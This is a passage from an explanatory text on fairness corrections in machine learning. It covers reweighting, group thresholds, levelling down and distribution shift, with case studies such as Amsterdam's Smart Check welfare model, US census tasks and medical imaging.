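A fairness constraint can also seem to improve accuracy when every label is correct. Suppose women are 5% of a developer's training data but half of the people the model will be used on. Without a constraint, the model will mostly learn to predict men's outcomes. A constraint that makes it fit women's records more closely may raise its accuracy in the real population, but simply giving those records more weight might raise it further.

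Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, therefore argue that researchers should correct the proportions first and measure the cost of fairness from there. Giving women their full population weight is not always best, because a few women's records would then have a large influence and the model might learn chance patterns from them. They recommend a compromise:

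weight on women = (1 − γ) × share in the population + γ × share in the training data.

The developer chooses γ, between 0 and 1, by testing several values on held-out data. In a simulation where the minority made up 10% of the training data and 50% of the population, the best weight was about 30%.

One experiment used 1,000 records from the Adult dataset, with women making up 5% of the training data and half of the test data. A model with a demographic-parity penalty was right 76.2% of the time and an ordinary model 74.8%, so the penalty seemed to add 1.4 points of accuracy. But an ordinary model with corrected weights reached 77.5%, so the model with the penalty was 1.3 points less accurate than that one.

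The argument is sound, but these numbers support it only weakly. About 11% of the women and 31% of the men in Adult earn more than $50,000. In a population with equal numbers of each, predicting a low income for everyone would be right about 79% of the time, more often than all three models. In another experiment, where women made up 10% of the training data, a model with corrected weights reached 83.1% accuracy, and adding demographic parity lowered this to 78.5%. Asiaee and Aryan call this 4.6-point difference the true loss of accuracy from demographic parity on this data. But predicting a low income for everyone also satisfies demographic parity and is slightly more accurate, so the true loss must be smaller.

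### Comparing thresholds with everything else

If the labels are reliable and the groups differ, equalising error rates usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Researchers have published hundreds of methods that they claim lose less accuracy than the simplest one, which sets a separate decision threshold for each group. Cruz and Hardt tested that claim by comparing 11,000 models and found two common flaws in earlier work.

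Comparisons of methods for equalising error rates across groups had two flaws. First, researchers usually set thresholds to make error rates exactly equal, while many competing methods left a small gap and so gave up less accuracy. Second, the methods started from different models, so a new method might look better only because its underlying scores were better.

To separate the quality of the scores from the effect of the constraint, Cruz and Hardt introduced a step they call unprocessing.

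1. Take a model trained by any method, and set group thresholds that make it as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness. This removes the effect of the constraint.
2. Do the same for every model, and pick the one with the highest accuracy.
3. Set new thresholds on that model's scores for each permitted gap in error rates, from zero upwards.
4. On fresh data, compare the results with all the original models at the same gap.

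Suppose an ordinary model has 82% accuracy and a gap of 30 points, while a fairness-trained model has 79% accuracy and a gap of 5 points, so neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises the second model's accuracy only to 80%, the second model's scores are worse than the first's. Applying thresholds to the first model to reduce its gap to 5 points should then give at least 79% accuracy.

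Cruz and Hardt ran this test on a medical survey and on five prediction tasks from a US census survey, such as income and employment, which had between 0.6 and 2.3 million records each. For each census task they trained 1,000 models, 50 from each of 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method, including the reductions method. The main tests compared four racial groups. On every task, setting thresholds on the most accurate model gave accuracy at least as high as any other model at every size of gap, within the 95% confidence intervals.

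The other methods can still be useful. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method, and applying thresholds to those scores then improved the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Cruz and Hardt suggest that such methods may produce better scores partly because they use more computing power. The reductions method took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model.

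The comparison covers only equalised odds on tabular data, where standard methods probably already produce nearly ideal scores. Results could differ for images and text. The comparison also measures accuracy against recorded labels, so it cannot show which method best recovers the truth when those labels are biased. US employers generally cannot use group-specific thresholds.

Later work shows that adjusting thresholds can increase the disparity it is meant to reduce. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* applied one threshold method to eight evaluations in areas such as lending, health care and education. When groups' selection rates initially differed by more than 20 percentage points, the method reduced the disparity in 9 of 14 cases. When they differed by less than 5 points, it increased the disparity in 3 of 4 cases. Four cases are too few to establish a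 rule, but the result is plausible because a correction can easily overshoot a small gap that is partly due to chance.

The study originally chose its thresholds on the models' training data. All five failures among the large gaps became improvements when the study either ignored very small groups or chose the thresholds on held-out data. Cruz and Hardt had used held-out data, so the two studies are compatible. A developer whose groups are already nearly equal may do best to leave the model alone.

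### Costs in lending and public services

Benchmarks may not show how much accuracy an organisation would lose by using a correction. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) examined problems in which a public body has to decide who gets limited help, in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. In an earlier project, which chose people in Los Angeles for social services meant to keep them out of jail, they had found surprisingly little conflict between fairness and accuracy. In the later study, they found the trade-off "negligible in practice" in several other policy areas too. This held across different times, programme sizes and protected-group sizes.

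One likely reason is that many people near the cut-off have almost the same score. Suppose a programme has 500 places, and a correction replaces 20 people who have a 30% risk of returning to jail with 20 who have a 29% risk. On average, the programme would reach only 0.2 fewer people who would otherwise have returned to jail. The loss would be larger if the correction had to select people much further down the list.

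In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) measured the trade-off in commercial lending, using 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. About 15% of the borrowers defaulted within a year. None of the models received sensitive attributes, but all disadvantaged a group defined by ethnicity and social position.

| Model | AUC | Impact ratio |
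|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| With adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

Reweighing raised the impact ratio to 0.85 and lowered the AUC by 1.1 points. The more accurate of the uncorrected models had the larger disparity, but the model with adversarial debiasing beat the logistic regression on both measures. A lender that still used logistic regression could therefore become both fairer and more accurate by switching to the debiased model, although the uncorrected neural network would be more accurate still.

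These losses in accuracy are small, but AUC measures them incompletely. It shows how well a model ranks borrowers across all cut-offs, not how many more loans would fail at the cut-off the lender uses. The lender also has little repayment data on the kinds of applicants it used to reject, whom a correction is most likely to admit.

### Levelling down

Average accuracy also doesn't show which group a correction harms. Suppose a screening test finds 90% of cancers in group A and 70% in group B. A hospital could satisfy equal opportunity by raising group B's rate to 90% or by lowering group A's to 70%, but lowering it would harm patients in group A without helping anyone.

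Philosophers call this levelling down. Lang's *Levelling down revisited* traces the objection to Derek Parfit, who directed it at telic egalitarianism, the view that it is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others. On that view, the hospital removes something bad when it equalises the two rates, even by missing more of A's cancers, which many people find absurd.

The objection applies to fairness criteria because they require equal rates but leave open whether to raise one or lower the other. A training algorithm picks whichever direction adds the fewest recorded errors. In Blum and Stangl's model, that can mean rejecting everyone in both groups. Exact equalised odds can require random decisions, like the lender's lottery in group A, which helped nobody in B. Cruz and Hardt note that this can make decisions less accurate than the scores allow for every group but one.

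But a correction that makes one group worse off may transfer a benefit to another group instead of levelling down. If a university has a fixed number of places, for example, any extra place for one group must come from another. Whether the transfer is justified depends on who gains and who loses. In Obermeyer and colleagues' simulation, the patients who lost places were healthier than those who gained them.

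Where there is no fixed limit, one group can gain without the other losing. In the example with missing applicants, recovering the right rule does not change any decisions in group A. Lowering group B's threshold in the lending example also did not affect group A, but it led to more defaults in group B.

Some corrections help one group a lot and harm another slightly, as when Kim and colleagues' correction of their photo classifier helped women and harmed men. A smaller gap doesn't show how much one group gained and the other lost, so a developer needs each group's error rates before and after a correction to tell whether it levels down.

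Egalitarians usually reply that equality is one value among several. On this view, the hospital that misses more of A's cancers makes things better in one respect but worse overall, so it should not equalize that way. *Egalitarian nonconsequentialism and the levelling down objection* (2018) argues that this reply is inadequate. Still, the reply gives developers a sensible reason to prefer a tolerance or a penalty, which lets them weigh equality against other goals, over a strict constraint, which puts equality above everything else. In an illustration by Cruz and Hardt, allowing a 5-point gap in error rates made the random decisions unnecessary.

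Other egalitarians hold that what is wrong is unfair treatment, not unequal outcomes in themselves. They can avoid the objection because they need not count it as an improvement when A's patients become worse off. If B's cancers go undetected because the developer never collected enough scans from B, then in their view the developer has wronged B, and the remedy is to collect more scans.

Some critics of the equality criteria would replace them with a minimum standard, such as finding at least 85% of cancers in every group. A hospital could not meet this by finding 70% in both. However, without better data on B, the hospital can meet the standard only by lowering B's threshold, which sends more healthy people in B for scans and biopsies. The standard also allows any gap above the minimum, so 99% in A and 85% in B would pass.

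Hardt and colleagues defend equalised odds on the grounds that it gives lenders a reason to collect better data, which means accepting some levelling down. The argument is reasonable if the lender can get better data soon and bears most of the cost until then. It is much weaker in medicine, where giving the hospital the same incentive would harm patients in group A.

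## Whether corrections hold in other populations

A correction's guarantee applies only to one distribution, the mix of people, features and outcomes in the developer's data. Most fairness criteria are averages over a group's members, so the average can change when the members change, even if the model treats each kind of person as before. Researchers call a difference between the training population and the population the model is used on a distribution shift.

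The lender in the earlier threshold example approved applicants with scores of at least 60% in group A and at least 40% in group B, which gave both groups a true positive rate of 80%. Suppose it opens a branch in a second city, where the scores are just as accurate but group B's applicants have the same spread of scores as group A's.

| | City 1, A | City 1, B | City 2, A | City 2, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
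| Approval threshold | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Applicants who would repay | 60 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Of these, approved | 48 | 32 | 48 | 58 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% | 97% |

In city 2, good borrowers in B are 17 percentage points more likely to get a loan than good borrowers in A. A single threshold of 60% would have approved 80% of good borrowers in both groups. The lower threshold for B made up for a difference that exists only in city 1, so it creates a gap in city 2.

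### What can change between two places

Every criterion that compares rates between groups still holds if only the group proportions change, because each group's own rates stay the same. For example, group B might be half the applicants in one city and a tenth in another.

The mix of features within a group can also change, as group B's did in city 2. People with the same features still repay at the same rate, so an accurate score stays accurate, but approval rates and true positive rates change.

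The link between features and outcomes can change too. Suppose that in a third city 60% of B's applicants would repay instead of 40%, but the scores of B's good and bad borrowers are each distributed as in city 1. B's true positive rate is still 80%, so equal opportunity still holds. But applicants in B with a score of 40% now repay 60% of the time, so the scores are no longer calibrated, and B's approval rate rises from 60% to 67%. Sometimes the link changes only in the recorded data, for example because two hospitals use different standards for the same diagnosis.

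*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) sets out conditions under which a fairness property is certain to carry over to another population. In the table, V stands for the model's inputs, A for the group and Y for the outcome.

| Property | Carries over if this is the same in both places | In words |
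|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(V given A) | Each group has the same mix of inputs |
| Equalised odds | P(V given A and Y) | Within each group, people with the same outcome have the same mix of inputs |
| Error rate at given inputs | P(Y given V) | People with the same inputs have the same chance of the outcome |

Even within one city, a lender's training data can differ from the population its model scores, because its records cover only the people it approved, while the model will score everyone who applies. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) examines how this affects a correction. Suppose groups A and B each have 200 applicants who would repay. In A, 160 of them score above the model's threshold, and the lender approved all 200 in the past. In B, 100 score above the threshold, and the lender approved all 100 of them and 25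 of the rest. The records for B therefore contain 125 good borrowers, of whom 100, or 80%, are above the threshold. The rate in A is also 80%, so the model appears to satisfy equal opportunity. Among everyone who applies, however, the true positive rate is 50% in B and still 80% in A.

Blum and Stangl showed that equal opportunity can undo a bias when good borrowers are missing from the data regardless of their scores. Here, though, the low scorers are missing. Kallus and Zhou proved that, under certain conditions, a model adjusted on such records stays unfair to the group that the old policy treated more harshly. They found this pattern in data on New York's stop-and-frisk policing.

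### Amsterdam's welfare model

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to screen welfare applications. At the time, caseworkers screened applications by hand and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of its investigations, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

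Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose workings people can inspect. It had 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them, such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

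Being flagged is the unfavourable outcome here, so a false positive is a person the model flags without good reason. The city chose to equalise the false positive share, which is the proportion of everyone in a group who is wrongly flagged, because officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This share is also practical to measure, since the city only has to check the people the model flags. Lighthouse Reports calculated it for the original model alongside other criteria.

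| Original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch people in the first three rows and against Dutch people in the last. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch people and 60% of the non-Dutch people in this data were investigation-worthy, so the data probably did not resemble the usual mix of applications.

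In May 2022 the city tried the model on applications from the previous year. Experts reinvestigated those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they tended to make the opposite mistakes.

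The developers then reweighted the training data by nationality, in the direction that the reweighing formula gives. They gave cases worth investigating less weight if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more weight if the applicant had a Western one, and did the reverse for cases not worth investigating. Afterwards, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share.

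The city did not try to correct for any other attribute. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, as did the gap between nationalities in the share of flags that were wrong. But in internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In its entry on the national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* page, the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

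In the 2023 pilot, the model screened nearly 1,600 live applications. The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, but from April to July according to the Algorithm Register. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

| | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by sex |
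|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, earlier applications | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, earlier applications | Almost equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, 2023 pilot | Dutch | Women |

The model also increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The city went back to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

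### Why the bias may have reversed

The reweighted model wrongly flagged men more often on the earlier applications but women more often in the pilot, and nobody has established why. Reweighting is an obvious possible cause, but it cannot be the whole explanation if the city did not alter the model before the pilot. Some other factor must have contributed, such as a difference in the applicants or the investigators' judgements, or chance.

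Reweighting may still have contributed to the reversal by nationality. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations with accurate labels to show that reweighting can move errors from one group to another. In one setting, a minority made up 20% of patients and had a disease rate of 13.5%, compared with 10% for everyone else. Reweighting increased the share of minority cases that the model missed by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 minority patients. About three-quarters of the apparent gain in equality came from this harm. Overall accuracy barely changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the harm.

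The training data are another likely cause. They covered people the city had already chosen to investigate, but the model had to score everyone who applied. Kallus and Zhou's theory also fits the direction of the pilot's bias, since the model wrongly flagged the same groups that caseworkers had. But the theory does not explain why the original model, which used the same investigations, had the opposite bias in its first test.

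The city's criterion also depended on the proportion of blameless people in each group. Suppose a model wrongly flags 30% of the blameless people in each of two groups. If half of each group is blameless, both have a false positive share of 15%. If 95% of one group and 80% of the other are blameless, the shares are 28.5% and 24%, although the model is equally likely to flag a blameless person from either group. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was too low because investigation-worthy cases were so common in the training data. Raising it would have reduced needless investigations, but might not have removed the difference between groups.

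The pilot was also small enough for chance to affect its results. Suppose half of 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 11% of the women and 9% of the men. Women would be 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but the two-proportion test used in audits gives z = 1.3, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With rates of 22% and 18%, the relative difference would be the same, but z would be 2.0, just past the usual cut-off for statistical significance. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He and others wanted about another year of testing.

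Data protection law kept the city from releasing individual records, so outsiders have had little chance to check whether the applicants of 2023 differed from earlier ones or whether investigators had judged similar cases differently. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, reporters sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned only totals. The city also failed to reproduce its own split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model did not exactly match its earlier bias report.

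Accounts differ on whether the pilot directly compared the model with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing the same applications as the model, whereas Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process.

### Moving a model between US states

Amsterdam is one case with several possible explanations. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger set of tests, which used US census surveys to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. The researchers trained a model in one state, set group thresholds that equalised selection rates by race there, and tested it in the other 49. A model that satisfied demographic parity in its home state could violate it elsewhere. Accuracy and the gap between groups could each rise or fall, with no pattern that would let a developer predict the result.

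Even when each state had its own model and its own correction, equalising selection rates reduced accuracy by less than 1 percentage point in some states and by nearly 5 in others.

Applying a model to a later year made less difference than applying it in another place. A national model corrected on 2014 data became slightly less accurate by 2018, but its selection rates stayed equal. This is encouraging, although four years without a recession is a mild test. The labels were also people's reported incomes, whereas in a system like Amsterdam's they depend on investigators' standards, which can change from one year to the next.

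Ding and colleagues also compared a single national correction with separate corrections for each state. The gap in the table is the national selection rate for white people minus the national rate for Black people.

| Model | National: accuracy | National: gap | By state: accuracy | By state: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 81.7% | 17.7 points | 82.8% | 16.9 points |
| With group thresholds | 79.2% | 0.3 points | 80.2% | −0.6 points |

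Separate corrections were about a point more accurate and equalised the national rates almost as well. A national correction can also leave gaps within states that cancel out nationally, much as pooled hiring data can hide disparities in individual jobs.

The choice of outcome also matters. More than 300 papers on fairness had used the Adult dataset by 2021, and its income cut-off of $50,000 was high for 1994, when about 88% of Black people earned less. When Ding and colleagues rebuilt the dataset with other cut-offs, equalising selection rates reduced accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000. A correction that barely reduces accuracy on Adult may therefore reduce it substantially for the same people if the predicted outcome changes slightly.

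### Moving a model between hospitals

Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to recognise skin conditions from photographs taken at 17 sites in two US states. On US patients, its accuracy differed by at most about 1 percentage point between age groups. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the largest difference was almost 13 points.

The researchers drew a diagram of which variables cause which, then tested each variable for changes while holding its causes constant. All three parts of the data had shifted, and none of the requirements for fairness to carry over were met. The Colombian patients were older, some conditions were more or less common among patients of the same age and sex, and the images differed even among similar patients with the same condition. In one group of older women, for instance, a typical Colombian case had five photographs and a typical US case had three.

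The second experiment tested a correction on a model that predicted which intensive care patients would stay longer than three days. The model was trained on patients in general units and then used in cardiac units at the same hospital. Before the correction, its accuracy differed between age groups by about 7 points in both kinds of unit. Adjusting the predictions to satisfy equalised odds by age reduced the gap to 0.8 points in the general units but raised it to 11.4 in the cardiac units.

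In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test with chest X-rays. They trained 3,456 models on images from a Boston hospital, using several correction methods, and tested them on datasets from Spain, Vietnam and elsewhere in the US. Correction worked well in Boston. For example, ordinary models missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those over 80, and some corrected models closed this gap with little loss of overall performance.

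Models that performed well in Boston usually performed well elsewhere, but their fairness carried over much less reliably. The researchers examined 16 combinations of diagnosis and protected attribute, such as fluid around the lungs and age. In five, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was positive but weak. It was stronger in the other eight, and was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a model with good fairness results at another hospital will be fair for its own patients.

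Few developers run such tests. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, notes that validation at several outside sites is still uncommon, and *The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis* reports that most studies give only overall performance. Evidence is also scarce outside medicine. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of five years of real decisions at a public employment agency, found few earlier studies of how such systems behave once in use.

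### Correcting for the wrong groups

A correction can fail in a new population because it targets the group that shows the disparity instead of its cause. The idea for *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) came from a chest X-ray model that worked better for one sex. Balancing the data by sex had not helped. Other researchers later found that men and women differed in how often their images showed chest drains and wires, which the model was using as signs of disease. The model did equally well for both sexes when the test images were balanced for these objects.

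The team recreated this problem in four datasets of images and text. In the X-ray version, the misleading feature was a pacemaker, which correctly indicated the diagnosis in 95% of training images of one sex and 80% of those of the other. In the test data, it was no better than chance. They then trained 306 models, using four correction methods and many ways of dividing people into groups. The table shows results for two methods that give some groups more weight.

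| Groups used in the correction | Accuracy for the worse-off group | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| The groups with the disparity (such as the sexes) | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Misleading feature and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Misleading feature, label and the groups with the disparity | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

The small drop in the second row could be due to chance. But across all methods and datasets, correcting by the groups with the disparity reduced overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments. Correcting by random groups usually reduced it too.

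For example, a dataset might have 100 images of each sex, with the pacemaker matching the diagnosis in 95 images of the first sex and 80 of the second. Balancing the sexes changes nothing because they are already equal in number, and a model can still get 175 of the 200 images right by relying on the pacemaker. Giving the 25 exceptions the same total weight as the other 175 images removes that advantage. But only five of the exceptions are of the first sex, so the sexes are unbalanced among them, which is why adding sex to the groups helps a little more.

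Alloula and colleagues conclude that a disparity between groups is not a good enough reason to correct by those groups. Amsterdam did this when it found a gap between nationalities and reweighted by nationality without knowing the cause. However, the researchers tested only misleading correlations, and they knew exactly which feature was misleading, while a developer may have no record of that feature.

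### Stating the expected shift

Whether a correction counts as a success also depends on the population the developer has in mind. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, argue that researchers often don't say which population they mean. Some want equal rates even if accuracy falls. Others want the best accuracy for every group, either on data like the training data or on a future population without the training data's bias. A method designed for one of these aims may be useless for another.

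There is a proof that methods that hide group membership from a model's internal vectors, including adversarial training, can improve accuracy only if the population in use lacks a bias that the training data have. If information about the group helps to predict the label in the training data, hiding it makes predictions worse on more data of the same kind. If it does not help, an ideal ordinary model already ignores it, so hiding it brings no gain. Yet most studies test these methods on a random portion of the same dataset, where, according to the theory, they cannot improve accuracy.

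A correction needs a suitable shift to succeed, but can fail even with one. Jones and colleagues added three kinds of bias to medical images, trained models on them, and tested the models on unaltered images. Hiding group membership from the models helped the disadvantaged group when the bias changed how disease appeared in its images and the group was easy to recognise. It helped little when the bias came from missing cases or false labels. When the group was hard to recognise, hiding membership substantially reduced accuracy for everyone, perhaps because removing signs of the group also removed signs of disease.

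In the X-ray study by Yang and colleagues, models whose vectors revealed less about patients' demographics were often the fairest at new hospitals. This seems to conflict with the result from Jones's team, but Yang's team measured gaps between groups, while Jones's team measured each group's accuracy. A model can have a smaller gap and still be less accurate for both groups.

### Remedies

A developer who knows how two populations differ can sometimes choose a model whose fairness is certain to carry over. One method keeps only inputs that satisfy conditions like those in the table by Schrouff and colleagues. In their intensive-care example, the method would have left no inputs, because the reason for a patient's admission affected nearly everything else and was missing from the data. The method also requires a correct diagram of causes. Statistical tests can reveal a shift, but they can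 easily miss one when there are few records from the new site.

Robust training is meant to prepare a model for shifts that developers cannot predict exactly. One version minimises the error of the worst-performing group. In the X-ray study, such methods closed gaps between groups in Boston but did not reliably do so elsewhere. Choosing the model that revealed least about patients' demographics was a more reliable way to keep gaps small elsewhere, and a developer can do this without any data from the new hospital. Given the losses that Jones's team found, the developer should also check that accuracy has not fallen for every group.

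Local recalibration has stronger support, since corrections made state by state worked better than a national one. In the two-city example, the lender could remove the gap by setting new thresholds with data from city 2. But it would have to wait for loans to fall due to see who repaid, and it would not learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. With 60 good borrowers in a group, an estimated true positive rate of 80% has a standard error of about 5 points, so the lender also could not reliably detect a small gap.

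Kallus and Zhou offer a partial solution that needs only the features of the new applicants. The lender weights each past record by how much more common that person's features are among applicants than in the records. In the earlier example, each low-scoring good borrower in B would count four times, because the lender had approved only a quarter of them. The 25 in the records then count as 100, and the estimated true positive rate falls from 80% to the correct 50%. This method works only if people with the same features repay equally often in both populations. It also fails if the lender never approved anyone with certain features, because there are no records of such people to weight.

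None of these methods covers every shift, so an organisation also has to monitor the model in use. Schrouff and colleagues suggest a silent trial, in which the model makes predictions that nobody acts on, followed by continuous checks after launch. Amsterdam did much of this and discovered the reversal that way. But monitoring reveals only the disparities someone looks for. The city had not checked whether applicants had children, and reporters found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents.
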